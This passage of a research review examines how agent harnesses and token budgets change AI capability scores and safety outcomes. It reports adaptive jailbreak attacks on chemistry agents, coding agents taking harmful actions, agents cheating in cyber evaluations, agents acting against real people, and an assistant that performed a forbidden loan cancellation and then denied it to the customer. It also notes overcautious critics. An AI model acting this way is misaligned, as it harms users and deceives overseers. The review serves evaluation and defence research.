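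The protocol also ties the effort to the misuser the evaluator has in mind. Misusers differ in their skill with harnesses and in how much computing they can pay for. They also differ in their knowledge of the subject, which they need to write good prompts and judge the answers. A reported ceiling therefore always applies to a particular kind of misuser. If a model can plan an attack only inside an elaborate multi-agent harness, that ability adds more to the risk from a state's hackers than to the risk from an amateur.

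METR's guidelines classify some failed runs as "spurious". If an agent fails because the harness cut off half the task's instructions, for example, the failure is spurious because a simple bug fix removes it and it shows nothing about the model's ability. METR also counts refusals as spurious, because a little fine-tuning would probably remove them. Evaluators correct spurious failures even on the final test tasks, by rerunning the task or counting the run as a success.

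A "real" failure, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. The evaluator tries to fix it on practice tasks but leaves it uncorrected in the final test. Some failures are tradeoffs, as when an agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Telling it to hurry would help on that task but hurt on others. METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only" and had not yet tested whether failures really fall into these groups.

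Elicitation can also push a score too high. If an evaluator keeps adjusting the harness on a set of tasks and then reports the score on those same tasks, the score partly reflects how well the harness was fitted to them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests exploring with two to five items, tuning on 70–80% of the rest and keeping 20–30% unseen for the final score. Its guidance covers automated tests of models, not agents, but the same flaw affects leaderboards whose entrants tune on the public tasks.

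METR works in a similar way when it measures what it calls a model's time horizon. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff choose a harness and repair spurious failures on a small development set. They then run the agent six times on each task in a larger test set, and finally check for cheating and for runs that had too few tokens.

### Compute-equivalent gain

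An improvement of ten points on a maths test is hard to compare with ten points on a coding test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They defined it in four steps:

1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with an amount of computing C, and measure its score p without the enhancement.
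2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same C, but with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the amount of training computing that would produce p* without the enhancement.
4. The gain is C′ / C.

Toolformer, a small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, maths and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much computing to train, so the tools improved performance by as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training computing would. Most of the 14 enhancements they studied were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

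Not all of these are harness effects, because Toolformer and several other systems in the survey involved changes to the model's weights. Among the methods that leave the weights unchanged, asking the model to reason step by step had a gain above 9 on many benchmarks. An agent called LATS had a gain above 10 on a short coding test, at roughly 80 times the running cost. Davidson and colleagues had too little data to calculate a gain for two other harness methods.

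The 2023 survey included no experiments of its own and expressed little confidence in any single estimate. A gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an enhancement as useful as five times the training compute, because more training tends to help on all tasks, while a calculator mostly helps with sums. AISI later wrote that research on elicitation had shown improvements equal to "between five and twenty times" the training compute. If that range comes from the 2023 survey, it oversimplifies the results, since many of the survey's figures are lower bounds and several exceed 20.

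Pimpale and colleagues later measured the gap between low and high elicitation directly, testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, reports their results as 33% with low elicitation and 62.2% with high. Starace also notes that METR, in its original time-horizon study, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of its models and less on the rest. METR treated the resulting figures as reasonable lower bounds.

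### Raising the token budget

AISI's recent work concentrates on a plainer form of elicitation, which is to let the agent run for longer. In March 2026 it published a study with the security company Irregular, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI gave each attempt up to 50 million tokens and used context compaction to keep long runs going, while Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget:

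`success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)`

Each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points for each. Gaining another 5.4 points would require doubling the budget again, from 50 million tokens to 100 million.

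Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. With a smaller budget, they would have scored zero on these tasks, and a reader would have concluded that the model couldn't do them. An attacker could easily afford the longer runs, which cost about $10 on average at the 50-million limit and never more than $60. AISI warns that its samples are too small to establish the true success rates and that it could not separate the harness's contribution from the model's.

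AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau, on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to get this gain, so under AISI's protocol an amateur who can pay for the extra tokens benefits about as much as an expert.

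The budget also changes estimates of how long a task an agent can manage. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent succeeds with a chosen probability. Evaluators fit a curve of this kind to the results:

`P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))`

The 50% horizon is the task length t at which the curve crosses 0.5. The 80% horizon is where it crosses 0.8, and it is shorter because success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. Neither horizon measures how long the agent itself takes, which is usually much less time.

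AISI's *More compute, more capability* recalculated the 80% horizon for cyber tasks at different token budgets. A run that succeeds after 6 million tokens counts as a failure at a budget of 2.5 million and as a success at 10 million, so one set of long runs gives a horizon for every smaller budget. For the best current models, the horizon rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

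The size of the effect depends on how new the model is. AISI had earlier estimated that cyber horizons double every 4.7 months, based on a budget of 2.5 million tokens. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, which would make the doubling time almost 40% shorter. Evaluations that keep the same budget for years can therefore understate progress. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

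AISI attributes the shift to the length of the tasks. In its cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, an agent uses thousands of tokens on work that takes a person a minute, millions on work that takes an hour and billions on work that takes a week. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed the 32-step network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. AISI now estimates that the network attack would take a human about 20 hours, up from 14 in its earlier study, and any error in such estimates carries over into the horizons. Long horizons are also hard to measure with existing task sets. METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. In a July 2026 review, it quotes an AISI post explaining that, without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates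 are too high to calculate a horizon.

### Where more tokens stop helping

The most detailed evidence on other subjects comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026). The team ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one simple harness with large budgets and compaction, and the agent could submit up to 999 answers per task. A run ended early if the agent kept submitting the same answer. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget increased past the top of each benchmark's usual range.

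| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested up to | Extra gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

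The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath set had only 12 problems. On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help little when an agent has no good way to check its work. McFadyen and colleagues leave other explanations open, including a harness poorly suited to the benchmark and a limit in the small model that graded the answers.

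In *More compute, more capability*, AISI reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the token budget increases from 1 million to 10 million. This is consistent with the table, which starts from the largest budget that other evaluators commonly use. Software agents gain from more tokens, but many evaluators already give them enough to get most of the gain.

McFadyen and colleagues distinguish between solving more tasks and solving the same tasks more reliably or with fewer tokens. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks and were more reliable on five, but used significantly fewer tokens on only four. A test with a small token budget favors models that use fewer tokens, so it is poorly suited to detecting the more consistent gains in tasks solved and reliability.

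### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

In February 2026 METR tested whether Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, harnesses that the two companies have worked hard to improve, beat its own plainer ones on its software tasks. METR usually runs models in ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent acts, reads the result and acts again, or in Triframe, where copies of the model propose several actions, other copies rate them, and the harness executes the best. A METR researcher compared ReAct with Claude Code for Claude Opus 4.5, and Triframe with Codex for GPT-5.

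Neither product harness was significantly better than the scaffold it was compared with. METR bootstrapped its results, resampling them many times to see how often the order would change. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost an even split. Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5%, so the evidence leaned towards Triframe. These percentages describe how sure one can be about which did better. They do not show that the horizons were equal, and the data could be too noisy to reveal a moderate difference.

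The comparison slightly favored METR's own harnesses, because METR compared each product harness with whichever of its two had seemed to work better for that model. Preliminary measurements had suggested that this was ReAct for Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. Earlier trials with other Claude and GPT models had also shown no major improvements from the product harnesses.

METR lists several reasons for caution:

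- Claude Code and Codex may need more tokens. Opus 4.5 had 8 million per run and GPT-5 had 16 million. Claude Code's curve had not clearly flattened, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million, and the preliminary horizon barely changed.
- OpenAI had a separate model, GPT-5-Codex, that might suit Codex much better than GPT-5 does. The researcher doubted that it would more than double the horizon.
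- METR's code for running the two products was "still rough around the edges", with some timeouts. Extra prompting against giving up early might have helped moderately.
- People mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it goes along, but METR's agents worked alone. The tasks probably also differ from ordinary use.

The transcripts fit the last point. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more for a user who didn't exist. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In several runs of another task, which limited how many times it could query a function, it used most of its queries in an automated script that never printed the results.

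### Why both results can hold

METR varied the harness and gave every agent plenty of tokens, while AISI kept to simple harnesses and varied the number of tokens. On software work, McFadyen and colleagues' curves are nearly flat at the budgets METR used, which agrees with METR's finding that four times the tokens hardly helped Claude Code. METR's comparison of harnesses might have come out differently under a tight budget, since the scores of Liu and Han's harnesses diverged widely once long trials counted as failures.

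Feedback explains some of the rest. McFadyen and colleagues ran each task with a harness that told the agent whether each submission was right, and again with one that only acknowledged the submission. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. The difference was smaller on SWE-bench Pro, where an agent can run code: 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on success.

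Unlike most people who use a model to answer exam questions, a hacker can usually tell whether an attempt worked, because an exploit either gives access to the machine or doesn't. Hacking, where evaluators are most interested in the limits of what a model can do, therefore combines large budgets with reliable feedback, and an agent can keep searching usefully for tens of millions of tokens.

The brand of a harness therefore matters less than a few of its functions. A harness that stops when the context window fills cannot use 50 million tokens in one run, however large the budget, so even AISI's simple setups needed compaction. Tools matter too. Starace compared three fairly simple harnesses on GAIA, and Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder questions varied by 28 points between them after he excluded runs spoiled by a software fault, or by 14 points if those runs count as failures. His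 baseline had a different web tool from the other two, which may account for part of the gap. METR's result is good evidence that two well-known products did not bring out much extra capability on its tasks in early 2026, but weak evidence about harnesses in general.

### Why a failed attempt does not prove a ceiling

One legitimate success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that one configuration did not do it on that occasion. Even several failures can miss a capability that more attempts would reveal. Suppose an agent has a 3% chance of completing an attack on each independent try. An evaluator who runs it five times has about an 86% chance (0.97⁵) of seeing no success, while an attacker who can try 100 times has a 95% chance of at least one. Six failures in six runs, the number METR uses per task, are still compatible at the 95% level with a true success rate of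 39%.

More runs of the same configuration would narrow the uncertainty in its score, but they wouldn't show how the model would perform in a different configuration. The argument for reading capability scores as lower bounds is that, after the evaluation, somebody may write a better tool, raise the budget or run an automatic search for a better harness.

A best-of-many score is a fair lower bound on what a model can do only under certain conditions, mainly that the successes are real. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and an agent that finds the answer in a leftover file has not shown that it could break in. The scoring rule also matters. McFadyen and colleagues credit a run with its best submission. When they instead counted the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success fell on most benchmarks. It fell most on HealthBench,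 where models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it. The best-of-many score is therefore too generous as a lower bound for someone who can't recognise the right answer.

A curve over budgets cannot prove a ceiling either, but it shows whether the budget was what stopped the agent. McFadyen and colleagues estimate the slope at the end of the curve from the last doubling:

`slope = [score(cap) − score(cap / 2)] / log₁₀(2)`

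Remaining growth is measured as the number of points gained per tenfold increase in tokens. Anything below 1 counts as weak, which corresponds to a gain of less than about 0.3 points from the last doubling. By this measure, all ten models tested on AISI's short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, and all six models on Terminal-Bench were still improving at 10 million, though slowly. A single reported score of 20% doesn't show whether the model would score higher with more tokens. In its July review, METR accepts a single score when more spending hardly changes the result, but otherwise asks for a measure that includes the returns to spending.

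The low end of the curve shows what someone can do cheaply, and the high end shows what a well-funded group could do. Irregular adds the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost starts high because small budgets produce few successes. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway.

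An agent's score also depends on how it uses its budget, which a single budget axis does not show. Dividing the largest budget for Humanity's Last Exam among ten separate attempts, and counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeded, raised the average score from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath the average gain was under 3 points, and the three newest models tested did worse than with one long run. Evaluators also usually take the scores for every budget from long runs, as AISI did for its horizons, but METR points out that an agent that knows it has a small budget may choose a different strategy from the start.

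Extending the curve beyond the tested range is risky. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) argues that some recent models keep improving with more computing per task than they used in training, and that this makes dangerous abilities much harder to test for. Measuring that far out takes a lot of computing. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026), some frontier evaluations now take hundreds of millions of tokens. AISI has released a tool that stops using tokens on tasks once the estimates are precise or stable enough.

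Safety also limits how evaluators can test agents. AISI used to give agents internet access in cyber tests because a real attacker would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute tightened its controls after some agents used that access to act against real people. If tested agents now have fewer tools than an attacker's would, their scores may fall further below what the attacker could achieve.

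Since no test can establish the most a model can do, evaluators have to allow for abilities they missed. Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", in which developers begin protective measures at a level of ability below the one they consider dangerous. Under METR's 2024 guidelines, evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, a second team then tries to make such an improvement.

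## How the harness changes refusals, rule-following and harmful actions

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and mostly test that training by sending questions straight to the model. In a product, requests reach the model through a harness, which can affect whether the model complies with a harmful request and how much damage follows if it does.

Researchers usually measure this with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests or attack attempts that end in harmful help or a harmful action. To find the harness's contribution, they send the same requests to the same model with and without the harness and subtract:

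`ΔASR = ASR(model in harness) − ASR(model alone)`

A positive ΔASR (change in attack success rate) means that the model does more harm in the harness than without it. Studies of coding agents usually compare harnesses with one another instead, because a bare model cannot act. An agent can have a low attack success rate because it cannot do the work or because it refuses everything, so the better studies also test it on harmless tasks.

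### Small average effects and one large one

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, registered his hypotheses and tests before collecting data, although he added one of the six models and one of the four benchmarks later. He scored 60,112 answers. Each model answered the same questions directly and in three simple harnesses:

- In ReAct, the model could use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad for up to five rounds.
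- In the multi-agent harness, a second copy of the model criticised the answer, and the first copy could revise it once.
- In map-reduce, the model split the question into parts, answered each part in a separate call and combined the results.

The questions tested for social bias, belief in common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed) and the ability to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. The models gave a safe answer 75.9% of the time when they received the questions directly. ReAct and the multi-agent harness each lowered this rate by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin Gringras set in advance for treating two conditions as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

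Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce handles those badly:

1. The harness receives a question with its answer options. A bias question might describe two people, ask which of them did something, and offer each person and "cannot be determined" as answers.
2. A first call to the model splits the question into sub-questions.
3. Each "worker" call receives one sub-question and nothing else from the original. Gringras logged 423 worker calls and found answer options in only eight, though about half of the original questions had options.
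4. The workers answer in free text, as if someone had asked them an open question.
5. A last call receives the original question, its options and the workers' answers, and has to pick an option.

On bias questions whose passage gave no answer, DeepSeek V3.2 made the biased choice 2.7% of the time when asked directly and 28.9% of the time in map-reduce. In map-reduce, a worker that never saw the option "cannot be determined" may name one of the two people, and the final call may adopt that answer.

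Gringras then put the options back into every worker's prompt and reran 200 bias and misconception questions on five models. This recovered 91% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama 4. The new prompt also told the workers to consider the options, a small change beyond restoring the missing text. A smaller test with LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, supports this result. LangChain's map-reduce chain, whose workers also see the original question, lowered DeepSeek's score by 4 points on 50 bias questions, compared with 28 points for Gringras's version.

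Much of the 7.3-point drop therefore comes from cutting up the multiple-choice questions, and is weak evidence about the model's willingness to do harm. The drop would still matter in a product that cuts up its users' questions in the same way.

### Chemistry requests in five science harnesses

Map-reduce altered the question, but Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) kept the request the same in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* and studied harnesses that scientists might use. They tested four GPT models, alone and in five published harnesses for chemistry and biology, on 50 requests for help in making chemical compounds more harmful. They sent each request three times and counted it as a success for the attacker if any answer was harmful.

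They also ran an adaptive attack, in which a program repeatedly rewords a request based on the model's earlier answers. Each table cell gives the attack success rate for direct requests, followed by the rate under the adaptive attack.

| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% / 56% | 4% / 2% | 10% / 10% | 4% / 2% |
| CACTUS | 4% / 36% | 8% / 60% | 14% / 66% | 2% / 24% |
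| ChemToolAgent | 20% / 76% | 8% / 60% | 10% / 42% | 4% / 26% |
| Biomni | 24% / 76% | 14% / 56% | 8% / 50% | 4% / 28% |
| STELLA | 2% / 62% | 4% / 54% | 8% / 50% | 2% / 30% |
| DrugAgent | 72% / 58% | 50% / 38% | 28% / 28% | 4% / 8% |

Under direct requests, DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's attack success rate from 2% to 72% but left GPT-6-Luna's at 4%. STELLA did not raise any model's rate under direct requests, but the adaptive attack succeeded more often in STELLA than against the bare model for all four models. Testing only direct requests would therefore have made STELLA look safe. With GPT-5.5, the adaptive attack succeeded on 27 of the 50 requests in STELLA and on one without it. Lee and colleagues ran the adaptive attack only once per combination because of its cost, so small differences could be due to chance, but the GPT-5.5 difference is too large for that.

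GPT-6-Luna's rate of harmful answers stayed at 4% in DrugAgent, but this offers limited reassurance because the model refused much less often there. It explicitly refused 46% of the direct requests when it ran alone and 9% in DrugAgent. The judges rated most of its DrugAgent answers as not harmful, though they weren't refusals either, and Lee and colleagues cannot say what they contained. If the model was trying to comply and failing, a more capable model might succeed.

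The harnesses that most improved a model's scientific accuracy were different from those that led to the most harmful answers. GPT-5.2 answered 62% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly on its own, 76% in STELLA and 28% in DrugAgent. Three GPT-5.5 judges decided which answers were harmful, and no chemist checked whether the advice would work. The results therefore show how readily the agents complied, but not how dangerous their help was.

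### Agents that act on a computer

A coding agent can do harm without writing a harmful sentence, for instance by installing a package that steals credentials. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) therefore evaluates agents by their actions. Its 212 programming tasks each contain a risk, either in the user's request or in material the agent comes across, such as a README file. Programs then check files, databases and server logs for the specific harm.

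Every task also has a harmless twin. A task counts towards a configuration's safety score only if the agent completed the twin in all four attempts, which keeps incompetent agents from looking safe. If the agent did the harm in any of its four attempts at the risky version, the attack succeeded. These are the attack success rates for five of the 11 models:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode | Pi |
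|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% | 77.0% | 42.7% | 44.2% | 45.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.6% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 19.8% | 24.3% | 33.3% | 28.8% | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.7% | not run | 20.9% | 23.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97.7% | 94.8% | 95.5% | 89.4% | 94.4% |

GLM-5.3 completed 96.2% of the harmless versions of the tasks in both mini-SWE-agent and Codex, so a faulty connection between the model and a harness probably does not explain the 48.6-point gap between the two harnesses. The small Qwen3.5-4B did harm on nearly every task in every harness. Feng, Xiong and colleagues conclude that the harness matters more for strong models, since a weak model's rate has little room to change. However, they calibrated the tasks to ones on which Qwen3.5-4B did harm in mini-SWE-agent, so that model's high rates are partly a result of the calibration.

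Which model looks safer can depend on the harness. Claude Opus 4.8 did harm less often than Qwen3.8-Max in Claude Code, by 12.4 points, but more often in Pi, by 9.0 points. With roughly 200 tasks per score, both gaps are somewhat larger than chance would usually produce.

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found even wider gaps with a different kind of attack. Each of its 2,653 tasks splits a harmful goal into steps that look like routine work on their own. Kimi-K2 carried out 24.6% of the goals in Claude Code, 71.1% in OpenClaw and 90.0% in IFlow, a harness for multi-step workflows. But Kimi-K2.5 carried out more of the goals in Claude Code (78.3%) than in OpenClaw (50.0%), and GLM-4.6's rate was also 12 points higher in Claude Code. These OpenClaw results contradict the paper's claim that attack success was consistently higher in OpenClaw and IFlow than in Claude Code.

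An AI judge scored these runs. AgentHazard has no harmless versions of its tasks, so Kimi-K2's low rate of harmful actions in Claude Code might reflect either good judgment or trouble using the tools there.

The number of steps tested can also change which harness looks safer. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the judge found harm after the first step in 23.5% of IFlow runs and 33.5% of Claude Code runs. After the third step, the rates were 67.6% in IFlow and 45.0% in Claude Code, so a one-step test would have wrongly suggested that IFlow was safer. These figures are rough, since Feng, Ding and colleagues list both 57.8% and 43.0% as this model's rate for full runs in Claude Code.

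Another benchmark, *HarnessRisk* (2026), reports that moving a model to a different harness can change the success rate of attacks against it more than fourfold. The safest model also varied by harness. It was GLM-5.2 in Nanobot and MiniMax M3 in OpenClaw and Hermes.

### Why an average says little about a particular pair

Other studies find that the harness makes little difference to safety. In Gringras's data, whether the models were questioned directly or through one of three harnesses explains only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, about a thirtieth of what the choice of benchmark explains. The comparison with benchmark choice is less informative than it seems, because the benchmarks measure different things and vary greatly in difficulty. For example, when questioned directly, the models passed 90.8% of the bias questions and 33.8% of the sycophancy questions.

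*Trojan Horse* (2026), which tested coding agents on repositories containing hidden attacks, concludes that security depends mainly on the model and that the harness only adjusts it. It advises developers to choose a model for its safety before choosing an agent for its tools. *The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) reports that SABER, a benchmark of coding agents, found nearly identical rates of harmful violations in three harnesses.

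Results from ShellBench, a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks, also suggest that the harness has a small average effect. Koc and colleagues classify 381 of its 721 grading criteria as safety criteria, such as not revealing private information in an email, and an attempt that misses any of them fails. A harness that made every model much less careful would probably have a clearly lower average pass rate than the others, but the averages for the five harnesses are close together. A smaller effect could still be hidden because the pass rate combines safety with correctness.

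V3AST-Bench shows how these results are consistent with a 48.6-point gap. Across the seven models that ran in all five of its harnesses, the model accounts for about 92% of the variance in attack success rates, the harness for 1% and the interaction between them for 6%, using the same formula as for pass rates earlier. *Trojan Horse* is therefore right about the average, at least when the models range from a 4-billion-parameter one to some of the strongest available. Without GLM-5.3, the harness averages range only from 58.7% to 62.9%. Nobody could have used the averages for the other models or for Codex to predict that GLM-5.3 and Codex would be a bad combination.

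Opposite effects on different models can also cancel out in an average. On Gringras's sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average by just 0.4 points, but the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4.

The sub-questions may explain part of this. For half the questions, Opus wrote sub-questions that repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. It resisted in 18.7% of those cases and in 46.0% of the others. Llama 4 repeated such details only about a quarter of the time, so most of its workers didn't know what the user wanted to hear. Gringras looked for this pattern after seeing the results, and other differences between the questions could explain it.

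Huyut's own experiment tested how well models follow ordinary rules when there is no attacker. He built a simulated bank with a 40-section manual, much of it paraphrasing EU consumer law, and ran four open-weight models in five harnesses on 156 customer cases. A case counted as correct if the assistant did everything required and nothing forbidden. Averaged over the models, the share of correct cases ranged from 87.3% to 92.1% across the harnesses.

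Qwen3.8-flash-next's scores ranged from 82.1% to 93.6%. It had the lowest score of the four models when it had to search for the relevant sections of the manual, and the highest when a second copy of the model reviewed its actions. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's scores stayed within a 2-point range. The test for whether harness effects differ between models gave p = 0.07, so Huyut calls this evidence suggestive but not conclusive. Gringras's much larger data set rules out equal effects across models (p < 10⁻⁹⁴).

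### When the test produces the effect

Some apparent changes in safety come from the form of the question. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open form. On the sycophancy questions, the models resisted the user's opinion 33.7% of the time in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open form. GPT-5.2 resisted most often in multiple-choice form (57.1%), and Opus 4.6 did so in open form (75.0%). On the bias questions, the share of safe answers rose from 94.3% in multiple-choice form to 99.2% in open form.

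A program graded the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge graded the open-ended ones, so these gaps combine the effects of format and grading. A harness that converts questions from one format to the other can move a safety score by many points even if the model's behaviour towards users stays the same.

Counting refusals causes similar problems. The simplest method is to search each reply for phrases such as "I can't help". Gringras used it in an earlier version of his paper, then switched to an AI judge, the method he had originally registered. He reports that with the phrase search, four of his five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or overstated, because the search tended to count an agent's long reasoning as partial compliance.

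In *Enmo Safety*, Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026) compared a refusal detector with an AI judge on 410 replies, and the two agreed on barely half. The judge also wrongly counted an attack as successful when a model, asked to summarise a document, mentioned the instruction an attacker had hidden in it. The researchers corrected the judge's rules and re-judged the later experiments.

The measured effect of a harness also depends on how a study combines repeated attempts. With GPT-5.2, DrugAgent gave at least one harmful answer in three tries on 72% of requests. Its average rate per try was 50.0%, compared with 1.3% for the model alone. Both measures show a large effect, but a smaller effect can change sign between them. With GPT-5.6-Luna and one simple rewording of the requests, STELLA lowered the average rate by 4 points but raised the share of requests with at least one harmful answer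 in three tries by 4 points.

A reviewer who reads only the conversation can also mistake a violation for a correct refusal. In 26% of the rule violations in Huyut's bank, the assistant carried out a forbidden action and then told the customer that it had not. In a typical case, it cancelled a loan after the legal deadline and then, when the customer asked for an exception, replied that the deadline had passed and it could not help.

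This happened most often in a harness that had the model write its list of actions and its message in a single reply. In several cases, the model put the cancellation on the list and then corrected its date calculation in the message. Huyut's customers followed a script that assumed a refusal, which may have prompted some of the denials, so the 26% is approximate.

### Which part of the harness is responsible

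The evidence is strongest for the effect of instructions. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras used a chain of four model calls and changed only the instructions for the reviewing calls. Instructions to check strictly for bias lowered accuracy on the bias questions for all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. The models started answering "cannot be determined" even when the passage gave the answer. Instructions to check strictly for misconceptions raised every model's score on the misconception questions, with the largest gain, 18.7 points, for Llama 4. With mild instructions and the same four calls, no model's bias score moved by more than 4 points, so repeated calls alone had little effect on bias scores.

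Instructions may also explain some of the harm models do in Codex. Its system prompt tells the agent to "keep going until the query is completely resolved", and mini-SWE-agent and Pi have no similar instruction. In one V3AST-Bench run, a user asked Kimi K3 to make internal support files downloadable without a login. In its reasoning, the model wrote that this would expose customers' data and considered pausing. It then cited Codex's rule against asking for approval and its instruction to work autonomously, made the change and published it. In another run with the same setup, the model interpreted the instruction as telling it to finish tasks, not to override safety judgment, and stopped.

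Feng, Xiong and colleagues did not rerun the tasks with the sentence removed from Codex's prompt. The sentence cannot fully explain the results, because the attack success rate for Kimi K3 was only 4 to 7 points higher in Codex than in the other harnesses, and the rate for Qwen3.7-Max was lower in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent. It is unknown why GLM-5.3 did so badly in Codex.

In Huyut's bank, adding 80 harmless entries about the customer's history raised the violation rate only slightly, from 9.6% to 11.1% (p = 0.02). How the rules reached the model mattered more. When the model had to search the manual and the search returned no relevant section, it broke a rule in 17.1% of cases, compared with 10.3% when the search worked.

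Lee and colleagues switched off parts of two science harnesses under the adaptive attack and found that the tools explained little of the rise in attack success. With GPT-5.5, attacks succeeded on 56% of requests in the full Biomni harness and on 60% with its tools off. In STELLA, the rate was 54% in the full harness, 52% without external tools and 56% without memory. With 50 requests, these differences are too small to be meaningful. All five rates are far above the 2% for the model alone.

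Nobody has yet shown why DrugAgent makes GPT-5.2 comply. The remaining possible causes are the harnesses' instructions, the added context, the repeated calls and how each harness routes work between those calls. Lee and colleagues did not test these separately, which is difficult to do. STELLA, for example, needs its code interpreter to produce a final answer, so they could not remove every tool and still have a working agent.

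### Harnesses that reduce harm

A harness can also make a model safer. CACTUS lowered the success rate of the adaptive attack on GPT-5.2 from 56% to 36%, but raised it for the other three models. Claude Opus 4.8 did harm on 28.7% of V3AST-Bench tasks in mini-SWE-agent and 20.9% in Claude Code.

Adding a reviewer produced the clearest improvement in Huyut's bank. The reviewer was a second copy of the model that checked each action or message against the manual beforehand and could block it. Violations fell from 9.6% to 6.4% (p < 0.001), and the assistant did not omit required actions more often than before. With the reviewer, the harness used about 1.8 times as many input tokens. The reviewer did not help with the 14-day limit for cancelling a loan. The assistant handled two thirds of those cases correctly with or without it, probably because both copies of the model made the same mistakes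 in counting days. Huyut suggests using ordinary code for such rules.

Gringras's critic had more mixed results. It raised scores on the misconception questions from 83.5% to 87.6% and slightly reduced sycophancy. But on bias questions whose answer was in the passage, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, because the critic made the models too reluctant to name anyone.

Khan and colleagues built a safety harness that screens requests for signs of danger, adds matching safety instructions, labels outside documents as untrusted and can replace a risky answer with a refusal. On a new set of tests with six models, it significantly lowered the unsafe rate for two, from 12.9% to 7.1% and from 10.2% to 3.6%. They ran each condition only once, and neither result would remain statistically significant after correcting for testing six models. For two models, the harness increased harmful behaviour on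 tasks with tools.

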